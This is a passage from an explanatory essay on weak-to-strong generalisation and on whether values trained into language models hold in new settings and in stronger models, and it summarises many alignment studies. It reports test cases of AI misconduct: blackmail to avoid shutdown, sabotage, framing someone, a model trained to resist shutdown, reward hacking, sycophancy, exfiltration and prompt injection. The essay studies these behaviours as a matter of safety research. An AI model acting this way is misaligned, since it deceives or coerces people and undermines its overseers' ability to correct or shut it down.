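A strong model can get cases right that its supervisor labelled wrongly, as well as cases that its supervisor never labelled. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain both effects with film reviews. Their supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if it occurs less often. The rule leaves all other reviews unlabelled.

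A model that only counts words can match this rule perfectly by giving a large weight to each of the two words and ignoring the rest. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and has no basis for classifying the unlabelled reviews. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways. Suppose a review calls a film "an incredible waste of two hours", and the rule labels it positive. SentenceBERT represents it much like other scathing reviews, many of which have correct labels. The classifier cannot easily label this review positive without labelling those positive too, so it fits the labels better overall by labelling this one negative, which is correct.

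The theorem that makes this precise mainly requires that wrongly labelled cases have many correctly labelled neighbours (a property called expansion) and that the model give most neighbours the same answer. Much the same reasoning covers unlabelled cases, where the model's answers follow from those for labelled neighbours. The table gives the worst results from five training runs.

| True verdict | Supervisor's errors | Strong model's errors on the same reviews | Strong model's errors on unlabelled reviews |
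|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The model corrected its supervisor on negative reviews but not on positive ones. The theory predicted this, because Lang and colleagues measured much more expansion among the negative reviews (0.85) than among the positive ones (0.50). This was a single task, and their measure of expansion is approximate, but a theory that can predict where correction will fail is still useful.

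It also explains why the reviewer's blind spot is much worse than her misclicks. When she rejects a good patch by accident, she has probably approved dozens of similar patches, and the model can't easily learn to reject that one without rejecting the others. But most patches similar to one that uses the date function unchecked also use it unchecked, and she approved those too. The model can fit all of these wrong labels and still fit every correct one.

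But which patches count as neighbours depends on the model's representation. She may correctly reject patches that don't check for an empty value returned by other functions. A model that understands the library well might represent those patches and the ones she mislabels as the same kind of mistake, and her correct labels could then outweigh her wrong ones. A better representation can help the model correct her, as long as it doesn't also make her blind spot easy to pick out.

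### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the improvement. They consider tasks where the answer is a number, such as a quality score for a patch, and measure error as the average squared difference from the correct score. Under certain assumptions,

strong model's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

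They call the disagreement "misfit" and measure it the same way, as the average squared difference between the two sets of scores. Suppose the reviewer's error is 0.20 and the trained model's scores differ from hers by 0.08. The model's error is then at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It treats each scoring rule as a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their scores. The rules that the strong model can learn form a region, and training picks the point in that region closest to the supervisor. If the region contains the correct rule and is convex, meaning that a blend of any two rules in it is also in it, then the lines from the trained model to the supervisor and to the correct rule meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the correct rule is therefore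 at least the sum of the squared distances from the trained model to each of them.

The company can calculate the disagreement from the reviewer's scores and the model's, without knowing the correct scores. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the disagreement closely matched the actual improvement. But a badly trained model also disagrees with its supervisor, so disagreement indicates improvement only if the assumptions hold.

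Convexity holds if developers train only the network's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of features, but generally not if they retrain the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which covers yes-or-no verdicts. It also partly relaxes the convexity assumption by blending several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

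### What the assumptions mean for values

If the correct rule is the intended one, the model must already be able to express it. For the payroll reports, some weighted sum of the model's features must equal the score the reviewer would give if she fully understood each report. If no feature tracks how much a report reveals about one person, no such sum exists, and training only the last layer on her labels can't create one.

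Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of their result for models that can only approximate the correct rule, to within an error of ε. This version adds a term that grows with √ε. If ε is 0.01, then √ε is 0.1, so the added term cancels the guaranteed improvement of 0.08 unless the constant multiplying √ε is small.

The inequality also applies only to averages over the training cases. If scores run from 0 to 1, a model with an average error of 0.12 could be completely wrong about 12 per cent of cases. If payroll systems made up 5 per cent of the training cases, the model could be completely wrong about all of them and still satisfy the inequality. Its average error would then be 1 if the company used it only for payroll.

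Models that are very good at predicting people, as OpenAI expects future ones to be, may be able to express both the intended rule and the rule of copying the supervisor. Training can then reach the copying rule exactly. If it does, the model's disagreement with its supervisor falls to zero, and so does the guaranteed improvement.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much a strong model can improve on its supervisor. For classification, the model's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training aims to reduce that disagreement, and the more it does so, the less room the model has to improve on its supervisor. The paper also shows that a model that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor becomes overconfident itself.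 Its confidence would then be a poor guide to which of its answers the company should check.

### Why pretraining helps, and where it stops helping

These theorems assume a good representation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines where it comes from. In its mathematical model, the concept to learn is a direction in a high-dimensional space. A randomly initialised model starts almost at right angles to that direction. For the difficult concepts in this study, it learns almost nothing from a realistic amount of data, even when every label is correct. Pretraining, which the study represents as finding the direction in which the data vary most, can start the model much closer. From there, training on weak labels moves it towards the correct direction on average, despite the supervisor's errors.

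In the study's three examples, the proof guarantees this only for models that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction. In simulations, it worked for models that started as far as about 50 degrees away.

The supervisor's bias determines how close the model is sure to get. After long training, the bound on its squared distance from the correct direction settles at

noise from individual training steps + 2φ²/μ²

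where φ measures how far the supervisor's labels push training off course on average, and μ measures how strongly the correct concept pulls it back. Smaller training steps reduce the noise, but no amount of labelling by the same supervisor changes φ. If φ is a tenth of μ, the second term is 0.02. If φ is twice as large, the term is 0.08. In the simulations, the model quickly overtook its supervisor and then stopped improving. With much longer training, it slowly slipped back towards her level.

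Real language models showed a similar pattern. The study trained 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken from different points in pretraining, to judge which responses were more helpful or less harmful. The labels came from a model with about a billion parameters. Roughly the first fifteen Pythia copies did not beat their supervisor. Later copies did, and their accuracy rose before levelling off. The best predictor was how easily a simple classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal activity, better than the usual measure of pretraining progress.

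This is good evidence that weak labels mostly point to a concept the model already has. It also suggests that a company could test whether the concept is readable before relying on weak supervision. But the test needs some correct labels, and in this study "correct" meant matching the preferences recorded in the datasets, so a concept of what the labellers liked would also have passed.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the model will inherit

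If a strong model filters out some kinds of error and inherits others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026) analyze this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for models that learn a weighted sum of fixed features. When such a model can express the correct rule, it inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest.

In the earlier example, the reviewer's error of 0.20 consisted of 0.12 that the model inherited and 0.08 that it filtered out. Suppose the company has a second reviewer who is careless but has no particular blind spots:

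| | Her error | Inherited by the model | Filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Second reviewer | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The second reviewer makes larger errors, but a model that learns from her ends up with less than half the error. Someone choosing between the reviewers by their test scores would therefore pick the wrong one. The same problem arises when weighting several supervisors. Li and Cai construct cases where the weights that minimise the supervisors' combined error leave the model with arbitrarily more avoidable error than the best weights would.

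Li and Cai prove that the company cannot, in general, find out which reviewer is better without paying for correct labels. They describe two situations in which the cases, the reviewers' labels and the trained models are identical, and only the unknown correct answers differ. In one, a model trained on the first reviewer's labels has a squared error 1 higher than hers. In the other, the model's squared error is 3 lower than hers.

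A few correct labels can be enough to choose between the candidate models. The number needed depends on how many differences between them remain unresolved, not on the size of the model's representation, so a company comparing three reviewer models may need fairly few. It could pay a team of specialists to spend months on a small number of payroll systems, then compare the models on those. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise while specialists can still work out the right answer.

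### When the supervisors are on unfamiliar ground

So far the supervisors have judged material they know, but they may also have to judge unfamiliar material, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests this by training weak supervisors on one kind of data and having them label another. The strong model trains on those labels and is tested on the same new kind of data. The experiment therefore shows what happens when supervisors label unfamiliar data, but not how the model behaves on kinds of data they never labelled.

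With ordinary training, the strong model did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 sets of corrupted photographs, even though it recovered about 60 per cent of the performance gap on clean photographs. Twenty weak supervisors that differed only in their random starting points performed about equally well on familiar data but varied much more on unfamiliar data.

The study's method, RAVEN, takes advantage of this variation. It trains the strong model on a weighted blend of several supervisors' answers and learns the weights along the way:

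1. Train the strong model on the examples where all the supervisors agree, giving each supervisor equal weight.
2. Train it on all the examples, alternately adjusting the model to fit the blend and adjusting the weights to bring the blend closer to the model's own answers.

For example, suppose three supervisors estimate the chance that a patch works at 90, 20 and 30 per cent. With equal weights, the average is 47 per cent, so training pushes the model slightly towards rejecting the patch. If the first supervisor has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the average is 64 per cent, so training pushes the model towards approving it.

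| Task and change | Weak supervisor | Ordinary training | RAVEN, three supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tumours in tissue, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, different years | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Harmless responses, supervisors trained on helpfulness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
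| Human-like conversation, supervisors trained on summaries | 57.5 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 83.0 |

The first three rows give accuracy, and the last two give win rates, the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's response. RAVEN was better than ordinary training on every task, but on the image tasks it recovered only about 16 per cent of the gap on average.

The tasks in the last two rows are the closest to learning values, and on these even ordinary training beat the weak supervisor. The change from helpfulness to harmlessness seems to have reduced performance very little. Without the change, ordinary training reached 61.5, but with only a third as many training examples. One possible explanation is that a pretrained language model has already learned a good deal about both qualities. Another is that the supervisors' standard for a good response to a harmless question carries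 over well enough to dangerous ones. The win rates can't show which explanation is right, and they depend on which responses GPT-4o prefers.

In most cases, RAVEN gave the largest weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no correct labels. Li and Cai's result means that no method can guarantee this. RAVEN favours supervisors who agree with the strong model, so it depends on the model's answers being mostly right after the first stage. If all three reviewers share the blind spot about dates, the model learns it in the first stage, and the second stage has no dissenting reviewer to favour. The study's supervisors mostly differed only in their random starting points. Its authors doubt that this captures how much human experts differ.

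### Accidental patterns in the data

The distribution can also change more subtly, when the same kinds of case appear in different proportions. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can do well in training by looking at the background. This link between animal and background is a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on it fails in the minority of cases that don't fit, such as a cow on a beach.

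In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) compare the share of minority cases in the data that trained the supervisor with their share in the data that the supervisor labels for the strong model. They prove that if the two shares are equal, the strong model always improves on its supervisor, given enough labels. If the shares differ, the strong model may fail to improve no matter how many labels it has.

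The table shows how much of each model's error comes from the spurious correlation, on a test where half the cases belong to the minority group. The figures follow from the paper's formulas for the simplest case, where the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. They are relative, because the actual error also depends on how different the two groups are.

| Minority share in the supervisor's training | Minority share in the strong model's training | Supervisor's error | Strong model's error |
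|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 5% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A supervisor is most reliable on the mixture of cases it trained on. A strong model that can't represent the supervisor's use of the background learns the supervisor's average behavior over the strong model's training data, so it learns best when that data has the same mixture as the supervisor's. In the second row, balancing the data removes this part of the strong model's advantage, because the supervisor has to label many more of the cases it doesn't understand. This is surprising because balancing is a standard way to remove a bias. In the third row, the strong model learns an error that its supervisor didn't have.

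Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four sets of images, using up to ten pairs of pretrained vision models for each. In these sets, birds were correlated with land or water backgrounds, age with gender, objects with backgrounds, and cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor scenes. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, the strong model improved on it most if its own data were skewed in the same way, and less as those data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the strong model improved on it more as its own data became more balanced.

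This could easily happen to the software company. Suppose it hears about the accountant's salary and adds many more reports on small groups to the training data. If the reviewer still believes that averages are always anonymous, she will approve them, and the model will be trained on more wrong labels than before. She needs to learn that averages are not always anonymous before the company gives her more of these reports.

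To address this, Liu and colleagues train the strong model a second time, using only the cases where it is most confident and a scoring formula that penalises it less for confidently disagreeing with a label. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the minority cases. It raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 model and data combinations, with mean relative improvements of 4 to 12 per cent depending on which of the four data sets was used. Accuracy on the group where the model did worst rose by 21 per cent for the birds, 4 per cent for the faces and 8 per cent for the cats and dogs.

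When the supervisor is biased, the method works partly by discarding minority cases, whose labels are the least reliable. This raises accuracy on images, where the strong model can learn what a bird looks like from the majority. Discarding minority cases would be riskier for the payroll model, because the reviewer's rule differs from her intent in the unusual reports, and the second round of training would contain fewer of them.

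The relation between cases and labels can also change. For example, a new privacy law might make the reviewer reject reports she used to approve. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this supervision drift and studies it in gene-expression data. Models trained on one type of cell carried over partly to another, but models trained at one point in time failed almost completely at another. A more flexible model did better on the original data, but on the later data its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. This is one small case in biology, with no language models involved, but it suggests that greater capability doesn't by itself protect a model from a change in what its labels mean.

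### From easy cases to hard ones

The company plans to train the payroll model on work the reviewer can judge, and hopes that the lessons carry over to work she can't. Researchers call this carry-over easy-to-hard generalisation. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions, such as primary-school science, often did about as well on university-level questions as models trained on hard questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the easier problems in a competition mathematics dataset, then used it to judge and improve solutions to the harder ones.

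These results were encouraging, but the easy labels were correct, and the models had probably read plenty of university-level science in pretraining. The transfer isn't automatic either. In OpenAI's chess test, training on easy puzzles didn't help with the hardest ones. A method also needs a way to identify the easy cases when its supervisors make mistakes. RAVEN treats a case as easy if all its supervisors agree. In a side experiment on the image tasks, training on those cases alone gave an average accuracy of 50.1 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent from training on everything with the supervisors weighted equally. Starting with the easy cases and then adding the rest, still with equal weights, gave 50.5 per cent. The full method, which also learns how much weight to give each supervisor, reached 52.0 per cent.

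Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, use a mathematical model to explain how the transfer can happen. A picture in the model can contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both. For a dog, the easy signal might be its face and the hard one its tail. The weak supervisor can only use the easy signal, so it guesses at random when a picture shows just the tail. But it correctly labels pictures that show both, and the strong model can learn from these pictures that tails also indicate dogs. It can then recognise a dog from its tail alone.

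With plenty of data, the strong model corrects its supervisor early in training, when it gets almost every new picture right but still disagrees with many of its supervisor's labels. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, training the model further, until it matched every label, removed the benefit and raised its error nearly to the supervisor's. With little data, the model can fit every label and still generalise well, but below a certain amount it memorises irrelevant details instead.

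The explanation depends on enough cases containing both signals. Suppose the reviewer rejects any report that lists people's salaries by name, and many of those reports happen to cover teams of one or two people. The model could learn from them that very small groups are a warning sign, and might then object to a report that gives the average salary of accountants in Leeds when there is only one. But if all the reports she judges cover departments of at least twenty people, group size doesn't vary enough for the model to connect the accountant's average with the reports she rejected.

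## Have the values trained into language models held in new situations and in stronger models?

A company that wants an honest model trains it on examples of honesty and hopes it will be honest in other situations too. Language models often apply what they learn well beyond the training examples, but what they learn isn't always what the company intended.

### Narrow training can have broad effects

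The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models (training them further after pretraining) on insecure code made them severely misaligned in general. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, mention similar results from training models to flatter users and from reward hacking in a developer's own training environments.

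Training for good qualities can also have unintended harmful effects. Liu and colleagues cite one experiment in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and much more prone to errors. In another, training models on a range of beneficial values made them more likely to tell users they were right.

Training good behaviour in some areas can also improve it in others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic scenarios that call for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas they had trained on, and maintained good behaviour much better under adversarial pressure.

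Emergent misalignment is a particular worry with a weak supervisor, because a strong model may recognise faults that she misses. For example, if she approves code without noticing its security holes, she may reward the model for code that it can recognise as unsafe. The model might learn only a bad coding habit, or it might learn to disregard users' safety. Experiments that fine-tune a model on insecure code don't show whether a few honest mistakes among many good labels would have the same effect.

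### How training on one value affects the others

Liu and colleagues measured these side effects for 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, choosing values concrete enough to test in a single exchange. They trained separate copies of four base models, which had only been pretrained, on one value each. The models came from the Olmo and Qwen families and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

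The study used two kinds of training. One showed the model 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response clearly fitted the value better. The other gave it model-written responses to imitate. Public data contained enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values, so the main comparison covers those.

To test the results, the researchers wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. For example, being honest might mean telling a user about a mistake, while being kind might mean not mentioning it. Another language model scored how well each response fitted the value being tested. The trained model's score for each of the 66 values was the average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

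Let a be the base model's score for some value, say honesty, and a′ its score after training on a different value, say kindness. The effect of kindness training on honesty is then

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same

(a′ − a) / a if the score falls

Suppose the base model scores 0.6 for honesty. If kindness training raises this to 0.8, the model has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1, so the effect is 0.5. If the score falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, so the effect is −0.25. An effect of −1 would mean the model never chose honesty after training. With 49 trained values and 66 tested ones, each combination of base model and training method produced 3,234 effects.

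### Similar wording is a poor guide to the side effects

Liu and colleagues then asked if a developer could predict the effects before training. Whether training on one value strengthens similar values depends on how one measures similarity.

One way to compare two values is to compare their written descriptions. A standard program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Another way is to compare the model's internal activity. For each value, the researchers collected responses that support it and responses that oppose it, then subtracted the model's average activity on the opposing responses from its average activity on the supporting ones. The result is a persona vector, a direction in the model's activity associated with acting on the value.

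They compared each measure with the actual effects by rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the pairs of values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The written descriptions scored 0.05, and the best methods based on internal activity scored 0.45. No measure of this kind could have scored much above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while kindness training may affect honesty more than the reverse.

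A correlation of 0.45 means that internal similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, which is useful but far from reliable. Much of the gain over descriptions came from using examples of behaviour. When the researchers gave the same kind of text program example responses instead of descriptions, it predicted substantially better without access to the model's internals.

This is a problem for training on written principles. People who write a constitution choose its principles largely by reading and discussing them, but training a model on one principle may also change how well it follows another that looks unrelated on paper. If the software company adds "be considerate to colleagues" to its model's instructions and trains on it, the company can't tell from the wording whether the model will become less willing to report a colleague's faulty module.

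Written principles may still be useful despite this result. The program that compared the descriptions was a small, general-purpose tool, and an experienced developer or a leading language model might predict the effects better from the same text. Liu and colleagues also trained on one value at a time, whereas a developer trains on many values at once and can explain how they fit together.

They did study small combinations, training an 8-billion-parameter model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a response that violated the values into the conversation, as though the model had given it. Models whose six values had similar persona vectors were more likely to return to good behaviour, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between the values' written descriptions was only 0.12, which could easily be chance. A set of principles can therefore seem consistent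 as written and still produce a model that is easily led into violating them.

### Different models relate values in similar ways

The side effects would be easier to manage if every model related values to one another in the same way, because a developer could study the effects in a small model and apply the lessons to a large one. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that models do. For each of the eight combinations of base model and training method, they used persona vectors to measure how similar the 66 values were to one another. The correlation between any two sets of similarities averaged 0.84 and was never below 0.75.

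Four of the 28 comparisons were between versions of the same base model, but leaving these out doesn't change the average. When a smaller and a larger model from the same family had the same kind of training, their maps correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, although the larger models had roughly four times as many parameters. So at these sizes, scale changed the relations between values very little.

Liu and colleagues also used the maps to sort 266 values that appear in real conversations with Claude into four groups, based on persona vectors from one Olmo model. One group covers careful reasoning and good work, and another covers professional norms and intellectual honesty. These groups matched the measured side effects of training better than two existing classifications did, even in the Qwen models.

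This agreement fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, but both families learned mostly from human writing, and the values came from a list that people wrote. The models were also far less capable than the best models of 2026. Two models with identical maps might still behave differently; for example, only one of them might flatter users.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic found poor generalisation in its own models. In tests during 2025, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests let the model use tools and act on its own. They think the model treated the test as the opening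 of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They first created thousands of scenarios like the tests and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

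They then produced new transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values and explained why it refused. Training on these brought the rate down to about 3 per cent, although the assistant took the right action in both sets of transcripts.

In a third set of transcripts, which was less like the tests, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (pieces of text, typically a word or part of one) of this advice cut the rate to about 1 per cent. The scenarios that resembled the tests needed about 85 million tokens to do as well. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct.

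That broader assessment matters because training can fix a model's behavior on one test without fixing it in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models.

Reasons probably help because they reduce the number of rules that fit an example. A transcript in which an assistant refuses to blackmail someone fits both "don't exploit people" and "don't blackmail people in stories about being shut down". An explanation of the refusal favours one rule over the other. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents that discuss how the model should behave and why. Two models that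 then received identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on how the documents had explained the behaviour. In Anthropic's tests of the method, adding the documents worked better than fine-tuning alone across fine-tuning sets of 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

A small experiment suggests that the content of the reason isn't the whole explanation. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put the final answer to maths questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. These were the shares of answers it boxed:

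| What the training responses contained | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| The boxed answer only | 10.3% |
| A sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers | 94.5% |
| A neutral sentence that doesn't mention boxes | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence said only that the question was one of a larger set. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why it helped so much. Other filler sentences helped less, and only the stated rule worked almost every time. If they had compared only the first two rows, they would have credited the reason with the whole improvement. Kutasov and colleagues' transcripts may likewise have differed in more than their reasons, since the better ones also came from more careful instructions and rewriting.

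Reasons can also spread bad values. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue against its own shutdown. Training with the most explicit reasons produced the strongest resistance to shutdown in new situations. A weak supervisor therefore needs to take as much care with her reasons as with her verdicts. If the reviewer explains that averages are safe "because nobody's salary appears in them", the model may apply her mistake to kinds of report she has never seen.

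### Shaping what a model expects of AI

If a model falls back on its pretraining in situations its later training doesn't cover, developers could try to change what it learns in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of the same text. They removed most discussion of AI from one version and added invented documents, such as news articles and stories, to two others. These documents showed an AI facing a difficult choice and behaving badly in one version and well in the other. They made up about 1 per cent of the text.

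They then asked each model what it would do as an AI assistant in several thousand situations, each with one good and one bad option. Some of the questions had documents about similar situations, and others, which came from textbooks, had none.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, matching documents | Bad choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
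| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most encouraging, because the improvement carried over to questions that the documents didn't cover. It also remained after the usual next stage, in which all the models received the same training as assistants. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

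But the test was fairly easy. Each question was a single choice between two written options, which shows what the model predicts a good assistant would pick, not what it would do over several hours with access to a company's files. In OpenAI's follow-up, the benefit faded as the tests became less like the documents. The results for bad examples are also less simple than the table suggests, because the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model after both were trained as assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove.

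Kutasov and colleagues obtained a similar improvement in a test that gave the model more freedom to act. They trained a Claude base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many described difficult conversations. However, the model may not have fully taken on the character these texts describe, since models trained this way gave different answers about their own beliefs than about Claude's.

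### Later training can erase a value

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it how to behave, so its values have to last through that later training. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small Claude model further reinforcement learning, and the versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show what would happen after long training on coding or business tasks that reward only success.

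De la Fuente and Conmy tested the effects of later training unrelated to values. They started with two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had trained on a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less attached to its own survival. One version had been trained only on example responses, while the other had first been trained on documents explaining the philosophy. Both had become much less likely to choose murder or exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system) in tests with fictional scenarios.

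They then trained both versions on the original model's own answers to ordinary questions. At the worst point, the version that had learned only from examples had lost 88 per cent of its improvement, while the one that had also read the explanations had lost 39 per cent. The values faded because the new training did nothing to maintain them, even though it didn't reward bad behaviour.

Both models' scores on graduate-level science questions rose during the same training, and a company that tracked only those scores would have seen steady progress. But the models were recovering ability that the earlier training had damaged, so these results don't show that gaining new abilities erodes values. Each curve also comes from a single training run.

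De la Fuente and Conmy found a partial remedy. When they mixed the ordinary answers into the values training from the start, the model kept most of its ability and the good behaviour. When they added the ordinary answers afterwards, the ability came back but the good behaviour faded. The order of training therefore matters, and a company that fine-tunes its payroll model on new software may need to keep including examples of the privacy decisions it taught the model earlier.

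### Fixes that work again on a larger model

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the widest test of alignment fixes at different model sizes. It follows up Anthropic's April experiment with research agents. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, devising training methods and testing them on several public benchmarks.

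The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions. Most of their methods trained the small model on selected examples of its own output. Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark for each fault to see whether the fix carried over to it. For example, agents working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, used tests with ordinary text, while in the withheld benchmark the model used tools.

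The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced the fault in almost every comparison when another AI invented scenarios and questioned the model over several turns. The agents needed varied benchmarks, because methods they developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

After the fixes, the models' ability to follow precise instructions, which the safety scores don't measure, fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their tests could miss a drop of about 10 percentage points.

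They then applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the methods worked there too. This is useful to developers, who can look for a fix on a small model with less compute and then use it on a larger one. But this result doesn't show that a model keeps its values as it becomes more capable, because the larger models received the training themselves.

Chen and colleagues showed that teaching a value through training improved the behavior of both a small model and a larger one. To find out whether values persist, a researcher would have to compare a model that has had this training with the same model after it has become more capable, for example through months of reinforcement learning or learning on the job. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

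Both questions matter in practice. A company that pretrains a new model from scratch has to teach it values anew, so it needs methods that work again. If the company then trains the model for months on difficult tasks, or lets it keep learning after release, it needs values that persist. De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment has the right order for testing persistence, with the values first and other training afterwards, but the later training only restored old abilities.

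Repeating the method also requires someone who can judge the larger model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because the benchmarks had known answers or clear scoring rules. The reviewer has no such benchmark for the payroll system. If T depends on her verdicts, applying it to a stronger model also repeats her mistakes.

In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet scores 156 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet's result is good for so little data, but the two models were almost equally capable, and the early version had already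 had some training in good behaviour.

### Why comparing generations doesn't settle the question

Each new generation of models is more capable than the last, so each is another chance to test whether trained values hold. By some measures, newer models are better aligned. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on the tests on which Claude 4 had misbehaved, and Anthropic has applied their methods to every model it has released since. OpenAI also considers GPT-6 Astra much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

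But training changed between these generations as well as capability. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tests and its successor in 4 per cent. The 6-point drop could mean that greater capability raised the rate by 6 points while better training lowered it by 12, or that capability lowered it by 4 points and training by 2. Under the first explanation, a much more capable model with the same training should misbehave more often than the successor. Under the second, it should misbehave less often.

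Changes in the tests make the comparison harder still. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have read about the scenario, but later models may have. Researchers also replace tests that models have learned to pass. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models that act by themselves, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. These could be new problems that came with greater capability, or old ones that nobody had looked for.

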